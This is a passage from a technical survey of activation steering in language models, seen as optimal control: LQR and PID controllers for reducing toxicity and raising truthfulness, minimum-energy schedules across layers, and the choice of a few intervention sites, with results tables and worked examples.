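The toxicity experiments are the ones that included the rerun of PID-AcT. Their most informative baseline is Setpoint-PID (S-PID), which Skifstad and colleagues built for the comparison. Like A-LQR, it measures the error during the run, and it uses the same directions and setpoints, but it computes the push with a PID formula and uses no Jacobians. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations over five runs of 1,000 prompts, the factor by which A-LQR reduced that percentage, and the perplexity of the text.

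| Model | Unsteered % | S-PID % | A-LQR % | A-LQR factor | Perplexity: unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 110 | 8.9 | 192.0 | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 23 | 8.95 | 11.68 | 12.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 28 | 9.0 | 375.9 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 43 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 30 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.9 |
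| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 27 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 17 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 | 2.32 | 1.12 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.9 |

Skifstad and colleagues describe the reduction in toxicity as roughly 30-fold to more than 50-fold, but the factors in their results run from 5 to 110. The highest factors mean little, because 0.04% of 5,000 continuations is two texts. Even so, A-LQR had the lowest or joint-lowest toxicity on seven of the eight models. On Qwen-2.5-3B, Mean-AcT reached 0.04% with about the same perplexity as A-LQR.

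A-LQR's effect on perplexity was clearest on small models. On Gemma-2-2B, it raised perplexity more than any other method did, while Mean-AcT cut toxicity to 0.50% with no increase in perplexity. On Qwen-2.5-3B, A-LQR more than doubled perplexity, and Skifstad and colleagues have no explanation for this. Perplexity barely rose on the largest models. MMLU accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points on the models up to 32B.

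The vectors also worked on prompts from another collection, the Jigsaw set of toxic online comments, where A-LQR reduced toxicity from 7.18% to 0.24% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.92% to 0.58% on Qwen-2.5-3B. These results support reusing the feedback matrices more directly than the similarity scores do.

### Truthfulness and its price

Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that gives mostly noncommittal answers scores low. They kept the cost weights from the toxicity experiments.

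| Model | Truth score: unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR | MMLU %: unsteered | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.2 | 58.1 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 41.6 | 52.1 | 60.6 | 67.8 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.5 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
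| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 | 78.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 75.4 |

The largest gains in truth score came with the largest losses in exam accuracy. On Qwen-2.5-32B, A-LQR raised the truth score by 29 points and lowered exam accuracy by more than 7. S-PID achieved about four fifths of that gain with about half the loss. On Qwen-2.5-14B, ODESteer, an earlier method based on differential equations, reached a truth score of 71.6 with an MMLU exam accuracy of 78.1%, which many users would prefer to A-LQR's result.

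The scores may overstate how well the steering would work on new questions, because Skifstad and colleagues computed the directions from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and tested on the free-answer version, which has the same questions. This affects all the methods that use contrastive examples, so it matters less for comparing those methods with each other.

### How much the planning contributes

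S-PID and A-LQR use the same setpoints, so comparing them should show what the Jacobians add. In the toxicity table, A-LQR looks far better on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, where S-PID ruined the text. Part of this gap comes from the tuning. Skifstad and colleagues chose the settings by toxicity and by Dist scores, which measure the share of distinct words or word sequences in the output. Dist scores detect repetition but not gibberish. On Qwen-2.5-3B, S-PID's output had a perplexity of 376, yet it had more distinct word pairs than the unsteered text. A weaker S-PID setting might have avoided the damage.

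An appendix compares A-LQR and S-PID on highly toxic prompts at several values of λ. At the same λ, S-PID reduced toxicity more. With λ = 1 on Llama-3-8B, it cut toxicity from 39.7% to 2.7%, while A-LQR cut it only to 13.2%. This fits how the controllers work. A-LQR trades off error against effort, so it stops short of the setpoint, as in the two-layer example, whereas S-PID's integral term keeps adding to the correction as long as an error remains.

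The same λ can therefore produce different amounts of steering. For a fairer comparison, the table pairs settings that leave similar toxicity. It gives the share of distinct word pairs (Dist-2), which falls when the text becomes repetitive.

| Model | Unsteered: toxic % / Dist-2 | S-PID: λ | toxic % / Dist-2 | A-LQR: λ | toxic % / Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.7 / 0.66 | 1.5 | 1.0 / 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.8 / 0.48 |
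| Gemma-2-2B | 33.2 / 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.58 | 2.5 | 1.0 / 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.0 / 0.63 | 1.0 | 4.7 / 0.58 | 2.0 | 4.2 / 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | 39.7 / 0.69 | 1.0 | 2.7 / 0.54 | 2.5 | 1.3 / 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.7 / 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 / 0.63 | 2.5 | 1.5 / 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 31.3 / 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.67 | 2.5 | 0.0 / 0.76 |

A-LQR did better on four models and S-PID on the two Gemma models. Planning seems to help, but much less than comparing ruined text with readable text suggests. More reliably, it widens the range of usable steering strengths (λ), which would help users who cannot tune the strength carefully. At λ = 2, S-PID's text had collapsed into repetition on most models, while A-LQR's remained varied. When inducing concepts, the effect also grew smoothly with λ. When Skifstad and colleagues steered stories toward football and churches at once, raising λ from 0.5 to 2.5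 increased the share about football from 14% to 90% and the share about churches from 2% to 62%.

### Larger states: video and robots

Full LQR becomes impossible when the state is much larger. In the video generator Wan 2.1, the state at one layer has about 88 million numbers, and a single Jacobian would fill 30 petabytes. Hong and colleagues therefore keep only 64 directions, chosen to capture the differences within 20 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair has the unwanted content and the other does not. With these directions as the rows of $P_k$, the reduced Jacobian is $P_{k+1}A_kP_k^\top$, which can be computed without forming $A_k$. The generator turns noise into a video in four passes through its layers, and the plan covers all four together.

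This method, LA-LQR, steers the representation of the prompt that the layers read. It reduced the average share of videos with prohibited content from 36.9% to 14.6% on Wan 2.1, and from 31.5% to 12.2% on HunyuanVideo 1.5. The best competing methods reached 26.1% and 28.6%, respectively. Videos steered with LA-LQR also resembled the originals less than those steered with other methods. On Wan 2.1, their similarity score averaged 0.61, compared with 0.67 to 0.83 for the other methods. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the removal of harmful content, which is plausible, but unnecessary changes would also lower the score.

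In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) applied the reduced method to robot models that predict future images along with actions. They steered the models away from activation patterns associated with a shifted camera, an unusual gripper starting position, or noisy images. The table gives the average percentage of simulated tasks that each model completed under these disturbances. The constant vector is a difference in means added at fixed strength.

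| Model | Disturbance | Unsteered | Constant vector | Reduced LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | Camera angle | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Gripper position | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Cosmos-Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Gripper position | 65.7 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
| DiT4DiT | Image noise | 15.6 | 43.3 | 48.9 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera angle | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
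| LingBot-VA | Gripper position | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The constant vector did better than Activation-LQR on image noise in Cosmos-Policy, but only at the right strength. Its success rate was 67% with a coefficient of 0.1, 33% with 0.15 and zero with 0.2. On LingBot-VA, neither method helped much. Its disturbed and undisturbed activations were hard to separate with a plane, and planning cannot make up for a direction that does not capture the trait. Across the models, steering tended to help less where the separation was poorer.

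### Every layer, every time

A-LQR steers all layers in every language experiment. Skifstad and colleagues justify this partly by citing the MERA study, although that study did not compare steering different numbers of layers. They report no test with fewer steered layers, either in their main experiments or in their appendices.

In the linear problem, steering at more layers can never make the best plan worse, because the correction at any layer can be zero. This doesn't show how much the extra layers help, and the guarantee may fail in the real network, where A-LQR feeds back only part of the error and every correction moves the state further from the point of linearization. The effect of steering at a given layer would be easy to test by raising $R_k$, which increases the penalty on steering there. A very high value effectively stops steering at that layer, and the recursion then plans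 the remaining corrections without it.

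## Minimum-energy schedules: how to divide the effort among layers

A-LQR penalizes errors at every layer. The planning problem is much simpler if only the final score matters. Nettasinghe and Joseph looked for the schedule (one steering strength per layer) that moves the final score by a chosen amount with the least energy. The solution depends only on the layers' gains, so most of their work went into predicting them.

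### A 32-dimensional model of the layers

The last token's state in GPT-2-large has 1,280 coordinates, so the Jacobian of a single layer has about 1.6 million entries. Nettasinghe and Joseph replaced it with a 32-by-32 matrix. At each layer k they chose 32 perpendicular directions of length one, the columns of a matrix $P_k$, and kept only the part of a departure that lies along them, $r_k = P_k^\top \delta x_k$. If $w_k$ is the strength of steering along $v_k$, the difference in means scaled to length one, the reduced model is

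$$r_{k+1} \approx \bar{A}_k r_k + b_k w_k, \qquad \bar{A}_k = P_{k+1}^\top A_k P_k, \qquad b_k = P_{k+1}^\top A_k v_k.$$

The model discards any part of a push that a layer moves outside the 32 directions, so its accuracy depends on choosing them well. One is the layer's steering direction, $v_k$. To find the other 31, Nettasinghe and Joseph averaged $A_k v_k$ over 128 prompts, carried the result forward through the average Jacobians of the later layers, and at each layer kept the part perpendicular to that layer's steering direction. The 31 directions at a layer are therefore directions in which pushes from earlier layers arrive. Replacing them with random directions made the predictions worse, especially on the harder tasks.

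The predicted gain of layer k follows a push through the reduced layers and reads off its component along the final steering direction:

$$g_k^{\text{pred}} = v_L^\top P_L\,\bar{A}_{L-1}\cdots\bar{A}_{k+1}\,b_k.$$

They calculated this for each prompt and then averaged the gains over the prompts.

### How well it predicts the gains

The tests covered ten collections of labeled texts, on subjects such as movie reviews, toxicity, irony and hate speech. For each collection, Nettasinghe and Joseph used one set of texts to compute the steering directions, another to build the linear model and a third to measure the real gains by applying pushes of ±0.1 in the full network. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured gains.

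| Model | Layers | State dimensions | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2-medium | 24 | 1,024 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2-large | 36 | 1,280 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The Spearman correlation compares only the ranking of the layers, while the Pearson correlation also depends on the shape of the curve. Neither would change if all the predicted gains were doubled. An error of that kind would not matter here, because the best schedule depends only on the ratios between the gains, and an engineer can find the overall strength by trial and error.

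Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that larger models are easier to describe with a small linear model. The predictions were best for the largest model, even though 32 directions are a smaller share of its dimensions (2.5%, against 4.2% for the smallest). But three models from one family are weak evidence for a general trend. Most of the improvement came between the medium and the large model, and some tasks did not follow the trend.

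The reduced model comes from the network's own Jacobians, so for very small pushes it can go wrong only if the discarded directions matter or if the gains differ between the prompts used to build the model and those used to test it. The near-perfect correlations show that neither was a serious problem in GPT-2-large. The predictions also stayed accurate over a range of push sizes. Average gains may be less accurate for single prompts in newer models such as Gemma-2-2B, where Skifstad and colleagues found varied middle-layer Jacobians.

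Computing the gains does not require the reduced model. Because the score is a single number, one backward pass gives its gradient at every layer, and the dot product of the layer-$k$ gradient with $v_k$ is the exact local gain for that prompt. The reduced model is more interesting as evidence that the effects of steering stay within a few dimensions as they pass through the network.

The measured gains across the layers rose steadily towards the last layers on some tasks, reached a broad plateau from the middle onward on others, and went up and down on others still. No fixed rule, such as always steering the last layer or the middle one, could suit all of these tasks.

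### The cheapest schedule

Write g for the list of gains and w for the list of strengths. In the linear model the score shifts by $g^\top w$, and the energy is $\|w\|^2$. To shift the score by D at the least energy, one solves

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top w = D.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|D| = |g^\top w| \le \|g\|\,\|w\|$. The energy therefore cannot be less than $D^2/\|g\|^2$, and it reaches this value only if w is a multiple of g. The constraint determines which multiple:

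$$w^* = \frac{D}{\|g\|^2}\,g, \qquad E_{\min} = \frac{D^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

This is the Gramian formula for minimum energy in the case of a single output, where W is just the number $\|g\|^2$.

Each layer thus gets a push proportional to its gain. Adding a little more strength at layer k raises the score at the rate $g_k$ and the energy at the rate $2w_k$. If the ratio of these rates differed between two layers, one could save energy by moving some effort to the layer that adds more score per unit of energy, so at the optimum the ratio is the same at every layer. Even a layer with a small gain gets a small push, because the first bit of effort at an unused layer adds almost no energy. A layer with a negative gain gets a push in the opposite direction.

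Suppose a network has four layers with gains 1, 2, 2 and 1, and the score has to rise by 1. The table compares five schedules that achieve this.

| Schedule | Strengths | Energy | Sum of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best single layer | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Both middle layers | 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Uniform | 0.167 at each layer | 0.111 | 0.667 |
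| Minimum energy | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |

Steering only the last layer takes 10 times the minimum energy, and steering only the best layer takes 2.5 times the minimum. Uniform steering takes 11% more than the minimum because the layers' gains are fairly similar. In general, the energy of uniform steering divided by the minimum is $1 + s^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the gains divided by their mean.

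### The test in GPT-2-large

Nettasinghe and Joseph tested the schedule in the full network with target shifts of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 in the final score. They kept each layer's share of the steering fixed and searched for the smallest overall strength that reached the target. They did the same for uniform steering and for steering only the last layer, a middle layer, an early layer or a random layer.

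The gain-based schedule used the least energy, or tied for the least, on every task and at every target. Uniform steering usually took about two to five times as much. Steering only the last layer often took about ten times as much, and steering early or random layers took even more, in some cases by several orders of magnitude.

The formula guarantees this result if the predicted gains are correct and the layers' effects are additive, so the experiment tests those two assumptions. They held well enough for pushes of this size. Agreement across the four targets adds little evidence, because in a linear system every schedule's energy is proportional to D², so the ratios between schedules don't change with D.

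The baselines did not include steering at only the best layer, although that layer could have been identified from the predicted gains with no extra work. Steering there takes energy $D^2/g_{\max}^2$, and the published ratios don't determine how far this is from the minimum. If one of the 36 layers had a gain of 1 and the other 35 had gains of 0.05, uniform steering would take about five times the minimum energy, but the best single layer would take only 9% more than the minimum. If seven layers had a gain of 1 and the rest had none, uniform steering would again take about five times the minimum, and the best single layer would take seven times. The broad plateaus on some tasks are closer to the second case, so spreading the effort probably saved a good deal of energy there. On tasks with a sharp peak, it may have saved little compared with steering at a well-chosen layer.

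### Energy or total length

The advantage of steering many layers also depends on measuring effort by energy. If we measure it by summed length instead, spreading the effort can at best tie with steering the best single layer. No layer has a gain above $g_{\max}$ in absolute value, so a shift of D needs a summed length of at least $D/g_{\max}$, and putting the whole push at the best layer achieves that. In the four-layer example, the minimum-energy schedule has a summed length of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the best single layer.

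Neither measure directly captures how much steering disturbs the model. Suppose four layers have the same steering direction and pass every change on unaltered. One push of length 1 and four pushes of length 0.25 then produce the same final state and next-token prediction, but the energy is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. The constant-energy comparison by Nelwan and Wicaksono depends on the same choice of measure.

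Squaring the lengths makes more sense if the harm comes mainly from large single pushes. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance from the point where it was made, so several small pushes might keep each layer closer to its normal operation. But small pushes in similar directions add up in the residual stream, and by the last layers the activations may be as far from normal as after one big push.

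### Length relative to the residual stream

Another measure of effort compares each push with the length of the residual stream at that layer. The Norm step rescales the stream before each stage receives it, so a fixed push changes the next stage's input less when the stream is longer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that the stream's length grows rapidly with depth in Llama 3.1 70B. Around the middle of the network, what each layer adds becomes much smaller relative to the stream. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) covers, the length increased by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base.

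One remedy is to set the steering strength as a fraction of the current state's length, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), so that a strength of 0.1 always means a tenth of that length. The same idea gives a new cost for schedules. If $n_k$ is the typical length of the stream at layer k, the cost becomes $\sum_k (w_k/n_k)^2$, and the cheapest strengths are

$$w_k^* = D\,\frac{n_k^2 g_k}{\sum_j n_j^2 g_j^2}.$$

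In the example with gains 1, 2, 2 and 1, suppose the stream has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four layers. The best strengths are about 0.01, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.23. The last layer gets sixteen times as much steering as the first, although their gains are equal. Steering only the last layer now takes 4.3 times the minimum energy instead of ten times. Nettasinghe and Joseph measured energy in absolute lengths, so a relative measure would probably make late layers look better in their comparison too. A relative measure would also fit CLaS-Bench's finding that later layers needed larger steering coefficients.

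### Change in the output

If the aim is to change one behavior and leave the rest alone, the most direct measure of cost is how much steering changes the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small push δ before layer k, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive

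$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G_k\,\delta, \qquad G_k = \Phi_k^\top H\,\Phi_k.$$

As before, $\Phi_k$ carries the push to the last layer. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the final state. In GPT-2 small, the eigenvalues of $G_k$ fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so two pushes of the same length in different directions can have very different effects on the output.

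This is why Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, set doses by KL rather than by length. They adjusted every vector until it changed the predictions on neutral prompts by a KL of about 0.1. At this dose, a difference-in-means vector against sycophancy shifted Qwen3-14B's score by 4.2, more than any of 320 random directions, though one in twenty of those shifted it by about 2.3 or more. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a related cost function, which uses the statistics of typical activations to estimate how much harm a push in each direction does.

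With KL as the cost, the best push at one layer has nearly the same formula as the minimum-energy schedule. If $q = \Phi_k^\top c$ is the gradient of the score at layer k, and $G_k$ is invertible, the push that shifts the score by D with the least KL is

$$\delta^* = \frac{D}{q^\top G_k^{-1} q}\,G_k^{-1} q.$$

Replacing $G_k$ with the identity matrix gives $Dq/\|q\|^2$, the shortest push. In practice $G_k$ is close to singular, so Wang and colleagues add a small correction before inverting it.

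They tested the formula on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and measured the KL among unrelated words after each method had produced the same change in the verb. The table gives the median ratio of the other method's KL to FishBack's, so values above 1 favor FishBack. The 8B results are for early and middle layers.

| Model | Same procedure with the identity matrix | Difference in means |
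|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 | 2.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 | 1.77 |

Difference in means still caused less unrelated change in roughly 30% of cases. Using $G_k$ had no significant advantage over using the identity matrix at the deepest layers tested in the two 8B models.

Wang and colleagues steer one layer at a time, but the same cost extends to schedules. Dividing a push among layers can lower the cost if pushes at different layers have different side effects. Suppose a push of strength 1 at either of two layers raises the score by 1 and also changes an unrelated feature by 1, and the cost is the sum of the squared changes in the final state. If both pushes change the same unrelated feature in the same direction, the cost is 1² + 1² = 2, however one divides the push. If they change different features, an even split reduces the cost to 1² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 1.5.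 If they change the same feature in opposite directions, an even split cancels the side effects and reduces the cost to 1.

By this measure, steering more layers helps only if their contributions differ. Splitting a push might therefore save little energy with Nelwan and Wicaksono's similar middle-layer vectors, and more with the distinct vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained. Checking this would require comparing how the pushes change the final state, because similar vectors at different layers can still change it in different ways.

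### From a concept score to generated text

Nettasinghe and Joseph measured the savings for a projection of the last token's final state in GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with less than a billion parameters. They did not test whether steering changed the model's text. Like a linear probe's reading, the projection can shift without the intended change in the text. Their pushes were also small, and visibly changing the text may require pushes so large that the layers no longer respond linearly.

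Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, compared schedules on generated answers. They used MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model what it believes and then checks whether it contradicts this belief under pressure to lie. Their schedule follows a bell curve over the layers,

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with center m and width σ. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B they kept the total amount of steering fixed and changed only its distribution over the layers. The bell curve produced more honest answers than a uniform schedule, a random one, or an even spread over a band around the best single layer.

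Their comparison with a single layer, which did not fix the total, gave mixed results. The table shows the honesty scores for three models.

| Model | Unsteered | Single layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Góral and colleagues report in one place that the bell curve beat single-layer steering on six of seven models, and in another that it did so on five. On Mistral-7B, steering one layer worked clearly better than the whole schedule. They tuned both methods on a quarter of the questions but report scores for the whole benchmark, including that quarter. When the gains peak in the middle layers, the minimum-energy schedule is also roughly a bell curve. But they found their curve by search rather than calculating it from the gains, so the experiment supports uneven schedules in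 general more than it supports the formula.

The GPT-2 experiments are also limited to steering the last token. In *Mean-field Token Steering*, Haider, Eldesoukey and colleagues (2026) study the least effort needed to steer all tokens together. They treat the tokens as a very large population of points on a sphere that influence one another through attention, and depth as continuous time. The effort is again the squared length of the control, averaged over the tokens and added up over depth. The optimal control is a feedback law that pushes each token according to its position and the depth. So far they have tested it only in two and three dimensions, where it split one cluster of simulated tokens into two. The control acts at every depth, and they leave open how well interventions at only a few layers could approximate it.

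## Sparse internal control: choosing a few places to intervene

The minimum-energy schedule intervenes at every layer, even where the gain is small. An engineer may prefer fewer interventions because they are easier to inspect, test and switch off. For a single score on a single prompt, the best K layers to steer are those with the largest absolute gains, because the energy required is D² divided by the sum of the chosen layers' squared gains. The choice becomes difficult when the same few interventions must produce several changes at once, such as a different change on each of many prompts.

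### Actuator placement in control theory

Control engineers call this problem actuator placement. In *Minimal Controllability Problems*, Olshevsky (2013) studied a demanding version of it, which is to find the smallest set of state variables to push so that a linear system with matrix A becomes controllable. The answer depends on the left eigenvectors of A, the vectors q for which $q^\top A = \lambda q^\top$. Without input, the combination $q^\top x$ of the state variables x is multiplied by λ at every step, and an input can influence it only through a variable with nonzero weight in q. If the eigenvalues are all different, the chosen variables must therefore include at least one with nonzero weight in each left eigenvector.

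Suppose a system has three variables, and its eigenvectors involve variables 1 and 2, variables 2 and 3, and variable 3 alone. Pushing variable 3 acts on the last two eigenvectors, and pushing variable 1 or 2 acts on the first, so pushing two variables is enough. In large systems, finding the smallest set of variables to push is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Olshevsky proved that even finding a set within a factor of $c \log n$ of the smallest size is NP-hard for some constant c, where n is the number of variables. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the variable that most raises the rank of the controllability matrix, comes within a factor of order log n. In the worst case, this is about as good as any fast method can do, and on random networks the greedy method almost always found the minimum.

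Steering requires much less than full controllability, but finding the fewest places to intervene is harder for this weaker goal. *Minimal Reachability is Hard To Approximate* (2017) is about finding the fewest variables to push to bring a system to one given state. The eigenvectors no longer help, and the task becomes what statisticians call variable selection, which here means finding the fewest columns of a matrix that combine to give a certain vector. The paper proves that fast algorithms cannot come nearly as close to the minimum as they can for full controllability. The proof leaves open whether a fast algorithm could come within a factor of √n of the minimum, so it does not support Ballotta and colleagues' claim that even the slightest improvement over pushing every variable is intractable. All of these results concern worst cases, and practical cases may be much easier.

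Often the number of actuators is fixed and the aim is to keep the energy low. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) examines several ways to summarize the controllability Gramian W in one number. Some of these measures have diminishing returns, meaning that an actuator adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set containing it. For such a measure, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible improvement. One example is the logarithm of W's determinant, which reflects the volume of states reachable with one unit of energy. In the paper's tests on 500 random systems, the greedy choice of 7 actuators from 25 always beat 99.5% of all possible choices.

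The trace of W is the easiest measure to maximize, because each actuator contributes a fixed amount and one can rank them, but it also increases when easy directions become even easier. The smallest eigenvalue, which determines the energy for the hardest direction, does not have diminishing returns. Summers and colleagues also offered a proof of diminishing returns for the trace of the inverse of W, a measure of average energy, but later reported an error in the proof in *TCNS Correction*. For this measure, *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017) derives a weaker guarantee, which depends on how far the measure departs from diminishing returns.

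Controlling a network through few actuators can also take a lot of energy. *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo, 2013) gives the example of a chain of n variables, each of which passes half its value to the next, with an input only at the first. The chain is controllable, but moving the last variable by one unit takes energy $4^{n-1}$, or 262,144 for ten variables. The paper also proves that in stable symmetric networks the worst-case energy grows exponentially with network size if the number of inputs stays fixed.

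This result applies only partly to steering. The residual stream carries a change forward at full strength unless later layers cancel it, so pushes do not fade as they do along the chain. The exponential growth also concerns the hardest state to reach, while steering usually aims at one score. That growth matters more when a few sites must control many separate behaviors, but good placement can still help a great deal. Ballotta and colleagues describe models of brain networks with 90 regions, in which inputs at about a tenth of the regions took about as much energy as inputs at all 90. The inputs were placed so that each remaining region neighbored one that received input.

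### Sites, directions and a three-part test

Zhang extended the placement problem to language models in a paper accepted at NeurIPS in 2026. The method starts from a library of candidate actuators, each with a site and a direction. The site is often the output of a single attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention) at one token.

For prompt i and candidate v, the first-order effect on the output score is

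$$g_{iv} = J_{i,v}\,u_v(x_i),$$

where $u_v(x_i)$ is the direction and $J_{i,v}$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the activation at the site. This is the gain of the candidate on that prompt. Collect the gains in a matrix G with one row per prompt and one column per candidate, and let q list the change that each prompt needs. If β holds the strengths, the linear prediction of the changes is Gβ. The task is to make Gβ close to q with only a few nonzero strengths, which is the variable selection problem again. It is harder than moving one score because each candidate has a single strength for all prompts.

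Zhang then runs the steered network and measures the real changes F(β). The intervention passes if it meets three conditions. The first limits the relative error,

$$\frac{\|F(\beta) - q\|}{\|q\|},$$

which is 0 if every prompt reaches its target and 1 if nothing changes. The second limits the side effects, usually measured as the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions on other prompts. The third limits E(β), the intervention energy averaged over prompts. Zhang's reference limits are 0.4, 0.001 and 2.

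Zhang calls an intervention that passes a "certificate", but it covers only the prompts in the test. The energy limit also bounds the error of the linear prediction, which is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L\,E(\beta)$, where L bounds the curvature of the network's response. Keeping the energy low therefore keeps the first-order predictions reliable. Since L is unknown in practice, the intervention must still be run in the real network.

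### Two selectors on a small example

Suppose three prompts need changes of 4, 1 and 1, and the library has three candidates with these effects.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change needed | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest rule, Top-k, scores each candidate once by $|g_v^\top q|$, where $g_v$ is the candidate's column of effects. A scores 16, C scores 12 and B scores 2. With two sites allowed, Top-k selects A and C, whose effects are redundant, and prompts 2 and 3 do not move.

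Driver-OMP avoids this by looking at what remains after each choice. It adapts orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard method for variable selection. With r for the remaining change, and leaving out terms for cost and side effects, its score is

$$\frac{(g_v^\top r)^2}{\|g_v\|^2}.$$

At the start r = q, so A and C tie at 16 and B scores 2. A small energy penalty in the full formula breaks the tie in favor of A, because A needs less strength for the same effect. Driver-OMP then fits A's strength at about 1, which leaves r = (0, 1, 1). Now A and C score 0 and B scores 2, so Driver-OMP adds B, fits both strengths together and reaches all three targets.

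Coverage-Driver instead measures how much of each prompt's needed change the candidates supply, capped at 100%. A covers one prompt, C covers three quarters of one, and B covers two. It therefore picks B first and then A, since C would cover less of prompt 1. It fits the strengths once, at the end. With two sites, both selectors give the same result. With only one, Driver-OMP would keep A, which gives a relative error of 0.33 but leaves two prompts unchanged, while Coverage-Driver would keep B, which fixes two of the three prompts but leaves an error of 0.94.

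Coverage has diminishing returns, so greedy selection has the 63% guarantee. This guarantee applies to the coverage score, not to the error in the real network. In the repeated experiments on multiple-choice questions and refusal, Zhang also weighted each prompt by the size of the change it needed. In the example, these weights give A a score of 4 and B a score of 2, so Coverage-Driver would start with A too.

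### Results on the prompts used for fitting

One task, indirect object identification, uses prompts such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". The score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Each prompt has a corrupted partner with the names arranged differently, and steering must make the score on the corrupted prompt match the score on the original. For GPT-2 small, the library had 576 candidates, the outputs of 144 attention heads at each of four token positions.

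The multiple-choice task uses Qwen3-4B and questions from the humanities and STEM parts of MMLU. The corrupted version of each question swaps the correct option with a wrong one, which changes the letter of the correct answer. Steering must restore the model's scores for the four letters to their values under the original order. The library for this task has 108 candidate sites, three per layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer.

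The table gives the relative error with at most eight sites, averaged over ten runs for the name task and three for each part of MMLU.

| Selection | Names | Humanities | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Coverage-Driver | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Top-k | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Greedy search in the real network | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Random sites | 0.75 | 1.21 | 1.17 |

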